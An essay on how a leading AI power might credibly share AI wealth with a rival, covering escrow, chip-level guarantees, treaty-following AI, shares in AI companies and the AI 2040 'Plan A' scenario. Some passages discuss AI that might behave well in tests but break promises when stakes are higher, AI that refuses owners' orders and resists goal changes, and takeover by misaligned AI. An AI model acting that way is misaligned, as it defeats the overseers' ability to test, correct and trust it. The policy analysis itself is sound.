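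The leader might therefore choose not to defend itself fully. It could leave certain data centres within reach of Chinese missiles, or limit its missile defences so that China kept a reliable nuclear deterrent. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against nuclear missiles so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

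Nuclear weapons would protect the rival's survival better than they would protect its income. China could plausibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a late payment would hardly be credible. Disabling the leader's data centres would be a more proportionate response to a missed payment, but the ability to do so would be harder to preserve, since the leader could build more centres or move them underground.

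Keeping up the deterrent would cost money too. Powell argues that a state may prefer to fight now if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If the rival in the example had to spend 30 a year keeping its sabotage forces effective, it would need 110 from the leader to be left with 80. The cost of deterrence would probably rise as the leader's technology improved.

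The leader, meanwhile, would have to live with an adversary able to wreck its economy. The rival might mistake an accident for a broken promise, or use its leverage to demand more. A deterrent can hold both sides to a bargain only if they agree fairly closely on what the bargain requires.

### Exchanging payments for security in stages

The leader could let the rival's leverage fall gradually and pay for each reduction. For instance, it might harden a few data centres each year instead of all at once. Suppose the rival's potential gain from sabotage falls by 10 a year, from 80 to 10. The table shows the payment needed each year to make waiting as good for the rival as attacking.

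| Year | What sabotage would give the rival each year | Payment the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 170 |
| 2 | 70 | 160 |
| 3 | 60 | 150 |
| 4 | 50 | 140 |
| 5 | 40 | 130 |
| 6 | 30 | 120 |
| 7 | 20 | 110 |
| 8 and after | 10 | 10 |

These payments are worth as much as 80 a year forever, but the rival receives most of the money while it can still retaliate. By the eighth year its income from the leader drops to 10, so it should have saved or invested much of the earlier payments. The leader would have to give up more than two thirds of its output in the first year. If the value of sabotage fell by only 2 a year, the first payment would be 98, but the leader would remain vulnerable for decades.

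Forethought considers a related arrangement in which both powers grow in proportion, so that neither gains a decisive advantage. Each would retaliate against small breaches by the other. Forethought identifies three conditions for this to work:

- Each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities.
- No single breach may be large enough to decide the contest.
- Both sides must be patient enough to care about future cooperation.

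The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. AI may be harder to observe, because one side could develop a decisive technology in secret. The leader may also be unable to control the pace. If its AI suddenly becomes much better at cyberdefence, the rival could lose several years' worth of leverage in a month, before the matching payments arrive.

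Another option is a fixed-term treaty. It might divide only the resources the parties expect to use within 20 years, with new talks before it expires. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A shorter commitment is easier to accept, but whichever party is stronger at the next negotiation will get better terms. Both sides might therefore race to improve their position as the treaty nears its end, and the treaty could collapse.

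### Guarantees from third parties

A court would enforce the promise in domestic law, but no court has power over the United States and China. A guarantor would instead need to hold something the leader wanted to keep. Patell and Guest propose escrow, in which an independent third party holds valuable assets that the leader forfeits if it breaks the agreement.

The assets in escrow have to be worth more to the leader than what it would gain by breaking its word. In the example, a dominant leader would save 70 a year by cutting the payments from 80 to 10. That saving would be worth 700, so the assets would have to be worth more than 700. If the leader had promised a fixed share of a growing economy, it would have more to gain over time by stopping the payments, and the escrow would have to be topped up to match.

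Timing is also a problem, because if the third party returns the assets on a set date, the leader can wait until then and break the agreement the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest assets that the leader can use while someone else holds them. For example, American companies might put many AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control, and use them over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

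A militarily dominant leader might try to take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. But if the leader merely stopped its payments, the host would have to decide whether to act against a country that could ruin it. A small state might accept an excuse or a bribe. A host with strong forces would be harder to intimidate but might make demands of its own.

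An automatic penalty leaves less room for hesitation. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council. Sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest see this as a rough precedent for a system that would lock or damage a state's own assets if it broke an agreement. But sanctions alone would do little to a leader that had outgrown the rest of the world.

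Forethought goes further and imagines the United States and China jointly building a military force to enforce their bargain. But a force strong enough to restrain a superpower would give great power to whoever captured it. Forethought hopes AI could control the force without serving either side, but both countries would then have to trust the AI.

### Limits built into AI chips

Some researchers want to build part of the guarantee into hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that each contain a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It can provide evidence of what the chip has done and restrict what the chip does in future. If somebody tampers with the device, it disables itself.

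Chips can't make a treasury transfer money. They could, however, slow the shift in power by stopping the leader from using its AI for certain military purposes, or by keeping the two sides' AI capabilities in balance. A treaty might also require both governments to renew the chips' operating licences every few months, so that a leader that stopped paying would lose computing power. (Plan A relies on a related threat to computing resources on both sides.)

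Both governments would first have to trust that the design had no hidden weaknesses. Such suspicions have a long history. People have speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest several solutions. Engineers from both sides could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want to make tampering as hard as possible.

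Duplication needn't be very expensive. In Aarne and Petrie's example, it raises the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the system's cost. But even a perfect design would be of little use if the factory built something different. Inspectors from each side would therefore have to watch production, and an independent organisation would test the finished processors. Devices would be assigned to customers at random, so nobody could arrange to buy a faulty batch.

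Inspectors might also examine one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would fall below 10 percent. But Aarne and Petrie think an attacker might need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model. They would rely on several independent checks, including surveillance by national intelligence agencies.

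The leader could also stockpile chips that lack the guarantee processor, or make them in a secret factory, and use them to train a powerful system outside the agreement. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, data centres and powerful chips. Small numbers of unregistered chips would probably still escape control, but they wouldn't be enough to train the most powerful models.

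Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop, which could be too late if the leader's advantage grows quickly. Restrictions on AI might also not cover inventions that AI has already helped to make. For example, a leader could use an approved system for general research, obtain a better missile defence, and then operate that defence without AI.

### AI systems that carry out a treaty

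A more ambitious idea is to have AI itself keep the promise. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that follow their owners' instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), before acting, the agent is meant to consider whether the treaty applies, decide whether the action is legal, and refuse if it isn't.

Suppose that AI agents run the American treasury and a new president orders them to stop paying China. Treaty-following agents would make the transfer anyway. Similar agents in the armed forces would refuse to plan an attack that the treaty prohibited. This could prevent a new government from breaking the promise, provided that officials couldn't replace the agents or do the work themselves.

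*Law-Following AI 3* considers two AI companies that want to split their future profits. Each company acts through its AI agents, so if one can't show that its agents will carry out the bargain, the other will be reluctant to sign. If governments come to act mainly through AI, they too may need a way to show that their agents will carry out a bargain in order to make any agreement at all.

*Mind The Gap* points out that the proposal assumes AI can interpret legal obligations and act on its own conclusions. An agent would also need reliable facts. If the treaty allows the United States to stop paying after Chinese sabotage, a dishonest American government could fake evidence of sabotage. Patell and Guest discuss the same danger for what they call active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They suggest simpler rules, such as a limit on where a weapon can operate.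 A treaty might similarly require payment unless both sides agreed to suspend it, so the agent wouldn't have to judge who had started a dispute.

China couldn't rely on an American assurance that the agents worked as promised. It would probably want its own experts to examine them, but the United States wouldn't want to reveal how its best systems were built. A body that both governments trusted could inspect them instead. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose an international network of AI safety institutes to audit advanced models. Such a network might also test whether a model would honour a treaty.

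Such tests can't yet provide a guarantee. Scholefield and colleagues explain that small changes to a question's wording can alter a model's results, and that testers can't foresee every situation. Britain's AI safety institute has acknowledged that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model might also keep every promise in tests but break one when the stakes are much higher.

The inspectors would also have to check that nobody changed the model after they approved it, because anyone with access to its weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. The guarantee processors might help with this. Another task would be to rule out secret systems that didn't follow the treaty, perhaps by tracking most of the computing power in both countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that verification would probably be much easier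 if an agreement covered only the most capable systems. Such a limit would help with a few leading models, but less with the many ordinary agents that would run a government.

AI systems may soon design most of their successors, so a treaty-following model would also have to refuse to build any successor that lacked its commitment to the treaty. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult and possibly dangerous. Developers might need to change a model's goals to correct a serious fault, and this safeguard would stop them. A government could also use the same method to make harmful principles permanent.

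The rival could also bind itself. Fearon notes that the declining state would keep its bargaining power if it could commit itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms. In the example, the rival might put its sabotage forces under an AI that would attack American data centres if the payments stopped, even when an attack would harm both countries. Forethought compares this with Dead Hand, a mechanism for nuclear retaliation, but expects that an AI could match its response to the size of the breach. This would work only while the forces could still get through American defences, and only if the United States believed the AI would act.

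The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that commitments of this kind make threats, as well as agreements, more practical. A rival that can bind itself to attack unless it receives 80 could also use the same ability for extortion, by binding itself to attack unless it receives 400. If the leader had already bound itself never to pay more than 80, the machines would start a conflict that neither government wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that such commitments could leave people with no way to intervene in a crisis.

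Forethought is unsure whether the great powers could enforce an agreement to share resources, but it is more hopeful than not, partly because they could combine several of these methods. It also recognises that officials may find the AI-based methods too strange to trust. Officials would have little time to gain experience with them, because the rival has to decide whether to acquiesce while it still has leverage. At that point, the systems meant to protect it may be largely untested.

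## Giving rivals shares in the companies that build AI

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would give rivals a share of AI wealth by letting them invest in the companies that develop AGI. The companies would operate under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares, including those in strategic rivals such as China. A rival would then own part of these companies rather than depend on annual payments from the leading country's government.

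Bostrom sees giving rivals shares as an extension of current practice. Foreigners can already buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, although insiders control both companies. He wants governments to encourage foreign ownership of AI companies, protect it better, and resist calls for nationalisation.

### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", which might sell three classes of share. Each class would carry a claim on profits, but their voting power would differ greatly. The numbers are illustrative.

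| Class | Votes per share | Who could own it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that agree to rules for responsible AI |
| C | 1,000 | Founders and other key parties, possibly with the same restriction |

The company might also cap any one country's stake at a high level, such as 20 percent of the shares. Suppose China bought 20 percent, all in class A, while the founders held 1 percent in class C and other investors held the rest in class A. China would receive 20 percent of the profits but have less than 2 percent of the votes, while the founders would have 91 percent of them.

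The United States would still regulate the company and could vet its staff, block unsafe products, or halt the development of more advanced models. It could also help the company stay ahead by subsidising it, waiving antitrust law or restricting its competitors' access to chips. Bostrom suggests that the United States might offer class C shares to countries that join its export controls. America's allies would then gain influence over the company, while a rival subject to those controls would get little more than profits.

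The model also works with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation. Bostrom takes no side between the two versions.

### Why an owner might hold back from sabotage

A state that owns shares in an AI company would lose their value if it destroyed the company's data centres. Sabotage would therefore cost the state more, even if it had paid full price for the shares, because an attack wouldn't recover that money. Bostrom adds that politicians and business leaders in the rival country could invest too, which would give them a personal reason to oppose an attack. A government that expects to profit from another country's AI may also take fewer risks to build its own first.

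However, a rival could sell its shares before attacking, and even bet on the price falling. To prevent this, the leader would have to forbid the rival from selling for some years. The rival would probably want a discount in return.

Selling shares to a rival at a fair market price transfers no wealth, because the rival pays for what investors expect the shares to earn. It might still value them as insurance, since they would pay most if the other country won the race. To transfer wealth, the leader has to sell the shares below the market price or give them away. A rival that has paid for its shares also loses more if the leader later breaks its word, which makes the commitment problem worse.

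### Company law instead of a treaty

Bostrom prefers shares to a new treaty organisation partly because courts and investors already know how to protect property. A company can also sell shares soon, whereas governments might need years to negotiate a treaty. Foreign shareholders would also have allies inside the United States, since rich and influential Americans would own shares in the same company and lose money if the US government seized it.

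American law gives this argument some support. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, which American courts will then apply. But the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their private property, and foreign owners can sue for that compensation. Britain had no such remedy in 1946, when Congress passed the McMahon Act and ended most of the cooperation on atomic energy that Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue after the Second World War. Britain then had to develop its own bomb.

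The constitutional protection has limits. Congress can tax a company heavily without taking it over, and the president can freeze foreign-owned property in a declared emergency. Bostrom acknowledges that an AGI company would be an unusually tempting target, because it might earn enormous profits, employ few people and be blamed for mass unemployment.

Bostrom therefore recommends further defences, some of which oil and mining companies already use in unstable countries. The company could assign some of its intellectual property to overseas holding companies and spread its data centres across several countries. American leaders could repeatedly promise not to nationalise it, ideally in laws and treaties. He accepts that a treaty might in some ways be more reliable than commercial law, and would welcome both.

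Foreign governments might also hold keys to a remote off switch. Suppose nine countries regularly send coded messages to the American data centres, which shut down if fewer than four messages arrive. Six countries would have to stay silent to stop the company, so China would need five partners, and it might not find them if most of the nine were American allies. Washington would have to accept a switch that could disable its most important company.

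### What a 10 percent holding would pay

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, and AGI Corp earns either 5 or 30 percent of this as profit and pays it all to shareholders. The table shows the yearly income from a 10 percent holding under invented tax rates.

| What the host government does | Company earns 5% of world output | Company earns 30% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $500 billion | $3,000 billion |
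| Taxes profits at 25% | $375 billion | $2,250 billion |
| Taxes profits at 25% and makes the company double its shares, taking the new ones for nothing | $188 billion | $1,125 billion |
| Taxes profits at 80% | $100 billion | $600 billion |
| Seizes the rival's shares | $0 | $0 |

Issuing new shares wouldn't harm existing owners if the company sold them at a fair price, because the money raised would make up for the owners' smaller percentage stake. Even without any interference, shareholders might receive no dividends for years, because a fast-growing company could reinvest all its profits. Class A shareholders couldn't outvote founders who preferred to reinvest.

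Heavy taxation may be a more likely danger than seizure. A tax would fall on American shareholders too, would probably be popular, and would give a foreign owner much weaker grounds to sue. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to impose special punitive taxes. But even ordinary taxes go mainly to the country where the company is based, and he thinks this might lead other countries to prefer a body that governments own jointly, like Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network.

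The holding would pay the rival enough to acquiesce only if the company earned a large share of the boom's output. In the earlier example, the rival could get 80 a year from sabotage. If it produced 50 by itself during the boom, it would need another 30 to acquiesce. If the company earned 30 percent of the combined output of 1,000, a 10 percent holding would pay the rival that 30. With a 25 percent tax on profits, the rival would need 13.3 percent of the shares. If the company earned only 5 percent of output, the rival would need 60 percent even without a tax, which is three times the maximum Bostrom suggests.

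Competition would reduce these payments further. If several companies sold similar AI, they would have to cut their prices, and more of the benefit would go to their customers. A rival would gain from these lower prices only if the leader let it buy the products.

### Promises to give profits away

A company could also promise part of its future profits to people who own no shares. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a promise, with donation rates that work like income tax brackets and depend on the company's profits as a share of world output. The table applies the paper's provisional rates to the same two companies.

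| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Donation if it earns 5% | Donation if it earns 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $800 billion | $1,800 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $10,000 billion |
| **Total** | | **$809 billion** | **$11,809 billion** |

The smaller company would give away 16 percent of its profits and the larger one 39 percent. An equal split among all people would give China, with about 17 percent of the world's population, about $140 billion from the smaller company or $2 trillion from the larger. Both sums are smaller than the untaxed income from a 10 percent holding, but China wouldn't have to buy anything.

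To estimate the cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost at the time of signing is about $650 million. That is roughly 60 percent more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that sharing benefits internationally could make countries less inclined to fight over them. But a rival government couldn't count on any particular amount, since the proposal doesn't specify who would distribute the money or how. The contract might also release a company from its promise to donate if its taxes and donations together became too high. The host government could then reduce the donations by raising taxes.

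In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova doubts that the clause would work in its original form, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below a threshold. The paper instead proposes a global dividend, with regular payments to individuals, starting in the poorest communities. An international fund might hold shares in AI companies to help pay for it. Shares give a legal claim that is harder to evade, but the fund would have to buy early and guess which companies will profit.

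How secure a dividend is also depends on its legal form. In Yelizarova's comparison, Alaska pays every resident a yearly share of its oil revenue, usually $1,000 to $2,000, but can cut the payment in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians protects its casino dividends in tribal law.

A global dividend would do less than a state shareholding to win over a rival government. The money would go directly to Chinese citizens rather than their government, and Beijing might see regular payments to its people from a foreign-run scheme as a threat to its authority.

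### What happened to Russia's reserves

A rival might worry that its shares could be frozen, as Russia's assets were. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 countries froze its central bank's foreign reserves, though its gold and Chinese currency were never at risk. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments have identified about €260 billion of the frozen assets, of which more than €193 billion is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors.

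The restrictions have since tightened. Until December 2025, all EU members had to agree to renew the freeze every six months. The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Sues Euroclear as EU Advances Plan* (2025) reported that EU ambassadors removed this requirement so that Hungary and Slovakia couldn't veto a renewal. DW reported that 25 of the 27 members supported an indefinite freeze. Under a related plan, Ukraine would receive a €90 billion loan financed by the assets and repay it only if Russia paid reparations.

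American and Russian envoys drafted a peace plan that would have released the money for use by Ukraine, Russia and the United States, according to Fortune (2025). Ukraine and its European supporters rejected the plan.

Yet Europe has hesitated to confiscate the frozen Russian assets. EU foreign ministers revived the idea in August 2026, but on the condition that no member state should bear undue financial risk, according to Blackburn's *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (2026). Belgium, where most of the money is, has wanted guarantees. Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) described the dispute as still unresolved in September. The European Commission was then considering a separate body to hold about €200 billion of the assets, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026).

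Russia has tried to get its money back in court. In May 2026, a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the central bank 18.17 trillion rubles, and an appeals court upheld the order, as Meduza's *Moscow appeals court upholds 18.17-trillion-ruble order against Euroclear* (2026) reported. But an EU regulation prevents the bank from collecting. The bank challenged that regulation in September, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

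The case supports Bostrom in one respect, since Russia still has a legal claim to the money after almost five years and a major war. European governments have reason to be careful, because other investors are watching. Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets* (2026) quoted Euroclear's chief executive as saying that international investors had begun to doubt that commitment. Sputnik has an obvious interest in publicising such doubts, but the concern is plausible.

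However, shares may be worth little to a rival that can't use them. If China attacked Taiwan, it should expect Washington to freeze its shares in American companies at once. The United States might welcome the threat of a freeze as a further deterrent, but Beijing would see it as a new way for Washington to pressure China. China could retaliate by seizing American companies' property in China, if that property was worth enough for Washington to care.

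Fear of scaring off investors would also restrain a dominant leader less than it restrains Europe, because a country that produced most of the world's output would hardly need foreign capital.

### Profits without security

Even if the shares were perfectly safe, they might not protect the country that owned them. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict sales of powerful AI, because systems that plan logistics and operate robots can also help an army. China could then collect dividends from AGI Corp while falling further behind militarily. He accepts that China might continue its own AGI project even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect them.

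He replies that China would have even more reason to run its own project if the American government built AGI in secret, or if a company sold no shares to foreigners. Owning shares might at least make the Chinese effort smaller or less urgent. If it became overwhelmingly clear that racing would probably end in catastrophe, the prospect of profits might persuade China to step back. Governments could reassure China further with arms control agreements or a non-aggression pact.

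Selling shares to a rival may be better than the alternatives, but the rival will compare the offer with what it could get by refusing. Voting rights don't make the offer as good as refusing, since the American government could overrule any decision shareholders made. The United States also reviews foreign investments on security grounds and can limit an investor's votes and access to information. China would get a useful income from its shares, but it would still need a deterrent of its own.

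### Founders and poor countries

Bostrom's model would also make founders and early investors extraordinarily rich. Some critics find this unfair because they think these people increased the risk of a catastrophe by building or financing advanced AI.

Bostrom answers that people invested under the existing rules, and that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. Governments could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, but he would rule out rates close to 100 percent because they would amount to confiscation. A higher tax on the company's profits would affect a foreign government's holding, though a tax on personal fortunes needn't. Founders who held the class C shares could keep control even after paying these taxes.

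Poor countries can't afford many shares. Bostrom concedes this but argues that nationalisation by the United States would be worse for them, because it would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with about 0.96 if all Americans owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any.

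The difference is small, and the comparison assumes that shares in AGI companies would be spread among people in the same way as other shares. Bostrom adds that charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares for people who can't, and that taxes on AI profits would pay for public services in many countries.

Giving shares directly to poor people might not help them for long. Yelizarova recalls that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most needed cash and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers became oligarchs. A fund that held the shares permanently and paid out the income would avoid this.

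### Governments as shareholders in 2026

Governments have become interested in owning AI companies, but mainly those in their own countries. In June, President Trump said that the federal government might take stakes in leading companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026). *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump wanted the American people to profit from AI.

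OpenAI then discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported in early July. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

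China was moving in the same direction. The Wire China reported in June that a state-backed AI investment fund was close to joining DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

These plans would share AI wealth within each country, but could make it harder to share across borders. American voters who had come to see OpenAI as partly theirs might object to selling a fifth of it to China. The direct cost to a foreign owner would be small at first: if OpenAI issued new shares to give the US government 5 percent of the company, a 10 percent holding would shrink to 9.5 percent. But the government's stake would hardly discourage it from raising taxes on OpenAI's profits later, because it would lose only 5 cents in dividends for every extra dollar of tax.

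## Settling the division before one side is far ahead

A rival that owns shares in American AI companies still depends on how future American governments treat those shares. It would depend less on those governments if it settled the division of AI wealth now, while it can still build advanced AI of its own. Neither country would yet know who was going to win, so neither would negotiate as the loser.

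This uncertainty makes agreement easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner of a race would get 90 percent of the two countries' combined output and the loser 10 percent, and that each side's utility is the logarithm of its share. The table lists the shares for China that both sides would prefer to racing.

| Chance that the United States wins | Least China accepts | Most the United States gives |
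|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 80% | 16% | 42% |
| 95% | 11% | 19% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If each side has an even chance of winning, each would accept a share as small as 30 percent to avoid the gamble. As an American victory becomes more certain, the range of divisions both would accept shrinks, until the United States is offering China only what China would have had anyway. An offer made after the lead is secure belongs near the bottom of the table, unless China can still do serious damage.

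### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, describes an early settlement in great detail. Its proposal, called Plan A, is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, delaying superintelligence by about ten years, to 2040. The project recommends this agreement but doesn't predict that it will happen.

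Like America, China has reason to accept because it fears social disruption and AI that nobody can control. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position (Alexander, 2026).

In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the agreement starts with a count of the world's AI chips. Companies that have bought more than about $100 million worth of chips declare them first. Within a year, the count covers every company that holds more than a hundred-thousandth of the world's AI computing power. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. Meanwhile, all new training stops, though companies can keep running existing models.

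Alexander estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would move these chips to licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors, and auditors at the chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. The scenario itself is slightly more optimistic, with each government confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

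Hidden chips would matter less each year, because the declared stock grows so quickly. Hamamoto's figures imply a world total equivalent to about 280 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2029 and 60 billion in 2034. If somebody hid 1.5 percent of the 2029 total, those chips would be only 0.007 percent of the 2034 total. By the project's calculation, a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But better algorithms would shorten that time, and a secret programme could use every published discovery, because Plan A makes almost all AI research public.

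Once the count is complete, companies in both countries resume training under a common ceiling on what their models can do. The two governments raise the ceiling together, and people everywhere can use the models. Because the research is public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the ceiling while researchers work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

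Equal AI wouldn't necessarily keep the American and Chinese economies at the same relative size. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, America's would become nine times larger relative to China's within ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Under the plan, countries also use tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo.

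Such a limit protects the follower only if the follower can grow that fast too. In the earlier example of two economies that start at 60 and 40, the larger one takes about eight and a half years to reach the limit of one doubling a year, and the smaller one takes five years longer. By then the larger economy has doubled five more times and is 32 times the size of the other. The limit would preserve that ratio forever. China would therefore need the chance to catch up before the limit took effect, so public research matters as much to it as inspections do.

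### Data centres that the other side can reach

Plan A would enforce the agreement by putting new data centres where their owners can't defend them. China would build its new centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its centres before they could be taken. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles the standoff over sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that both governments would make themselves vulnerable on purpose.

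The arrangement is also meant to prevent a faster race later. Kokotajlo points out that the world's computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so two governments that abandoned it might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much. Destroying the new centres would return both to roughly the computing power they had when they signed.

This partly solves the commitment problem. The rival keeps its leverage as the leader grows richer, because the new wealth comes from machines that the rival can disable. But Friedman warns that vulnerable data centres could encourage a first strike. The owner of an exposed data centre may feel it has to act first, whereas the owner of a nuclear submarine can wait during a false alarm because the submarine can survive an attack and retaliate.

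Losing computing power might also hurt the two countries unequally. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, describes a scenario in which China decides that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain by destroying everyone's computing power, even if nobody had broken the agreement.

Canada might refuse to take part. One sceptic quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if their country was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz doesn't think getting Canada to agree is an especially hard part of the plan if the country profits enough.

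### What other countries receive

Most other countries join the agreement in its first year and follow its rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" and thinks the agreement could work without it, because no other country can do much with AI by itself. Friedman disagrees because the chip industry depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and each would bargain for its own security guarantees, exemptions and profits.

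The scenario divides the world's computing power and robots in fixed proportions, with 35 percent going to the United States, 20 percent to China and 45 percent to everyone else. Most of that 45 percent goes to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make chips. Poor countries without nuclear weapons, data centres or a chip industry would get little.

The cash payments are even less equal. By Hamamoto's account, every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The plan acknowledges that this is unfair and calls it a concession to political reality.

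### What the United States would get for giving up its lead

China would hold about 36 percent of the computing power and robots that go to the two powers. If output were split the same way, both sides in the opening example would accept this division when the American chance of winning was 50 or 80 percent, but the United States would refuse it at 95 percent. The deal would also require the United States to publish its companies' research and leave its newest data centres exposed.

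The authors think that the American lead is worth much less than it seems, because the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72 percent under Plan A and 25 percent in a race at nearly full speed. On these figures, the United States would do about as well by settling for a 35 percent share under Plan A as by racing and winning everything, since a 72 percent chance of 35 percent and a 25 percent chance of the whole are both worth about 25 percent on average.

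The result depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race at 55 percent. Winning everything would then be worth 55 percent on average, and Plan A at most 28 percent, even on the authors' most hopeful estimate of its safety. A government that shared Greenblatt's view could still prefer Plan A, since 35 percent of a vastly larger economy might give it most of what it wants, but it would have to care more about avoiding disaster than about outranking China.

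Five authors' estimates of the chance that Plan A will happen range from 3 to 15 percent. All five consider an unrestrained race the most likely course, at 25 to 50 percent. Rodriguez and Cox give a slightly higher range, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A or something like it.

An agreement might also fail after both sides had signed it. According to Friedman, the project's own analysis found a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance of signing is 3 to 15 percent, the chance that the two countries sign such an agreement and keep it largely intact for a decade is only about 2 to 8 percent.

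Alexander thinks the greatest risk of moving too slowly is that the agreement will break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after the two countries fell out over Ukraine. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university laboratory could train a dangerous model on its own machines, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. The goal of Plan A is therefore to finish its work on AI safety within about ten years.

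Since publishing the plan, the project has become more open to the United States acting first. In August 2026 it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies and then invite China to follow. American restraint would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have fewer advanced American models to learn from. The United States would give up some speed before receiving any promise in return, but it might lose little of its lead.

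### Who gets the resources in space?

A settlement covering only the Earth could soon be out of date, since a temporary lead might let one country claim most of the solar system. The United States already has a large advantage in space. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) suggests that SpaceX could give it around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. In November, President Trump asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law, as Dinner (2026) reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*.

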